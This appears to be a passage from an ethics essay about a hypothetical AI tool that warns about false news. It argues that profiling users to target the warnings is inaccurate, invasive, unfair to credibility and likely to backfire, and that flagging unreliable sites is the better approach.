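A serious argument supports aiming warnings at people likely to hold false beliefs. The imaginary tool's warnings were usually right for heavy consumers of false news but usually wrong for ordinary readers, so showing them only to heavy consumers would prevent most of the mistaken warnings.

To do that, though, the tool would have to identify the believers, and it would make mistakes about people as well as articles. Suppose 1% of 10,000 users hold a dangerous belief, and a profiling system identifies 90% of them but also wrongly picks out 5% of everyone else. It would select 90 believers and 495 other people, so only about 15% of the people it selected would hold the belief.

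People whom an AI warning system correctly identified as believing false news might have more reason to complain than those it misidentified. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes an AI system that infers people's motivations from how they use their devices. Its ethics section warns that people may dislike being "perceived" by an AI, especially if its conclusions are critical, and stresses explicit consent. A tool meant for people who would refuse it can't rely on consent. A list of everyone who holds a suspect belief would also be useful to an employer or a hostile government.

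Singling people out can also be unfair if it makes others less willing to believe them. Coady argues that calling people conspiracy theorists makes others give their word less credence than it deserves. If a profile had the same effect, the tool or the people running it might dismiss a justified complaint about a wrong warning because of who made it.

Targeting could also strengthen the beliefs it was meant to weaken. Sunstein and Vermeule describe how members of isolated groups come to feel that outsiders are watching them, and so see plots in harmless actions, which psychologists call the sinister attribution error. If a tool did monitor people for signs of conspiracy belief, they would be right to think they were being watched.

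Targeting content would be better than targeting people. A tool that warned only on sites with a long record of falsehoods would achieve much of the gain in accuracy without profiling anyone, and heavy readers of those sites would still see most of its warnings. The tool would miss the flu post if it came from an ordinary account, but profiling would probably miss the man too, since he isn't a conspiracy theorist and has only believed one bad inference.
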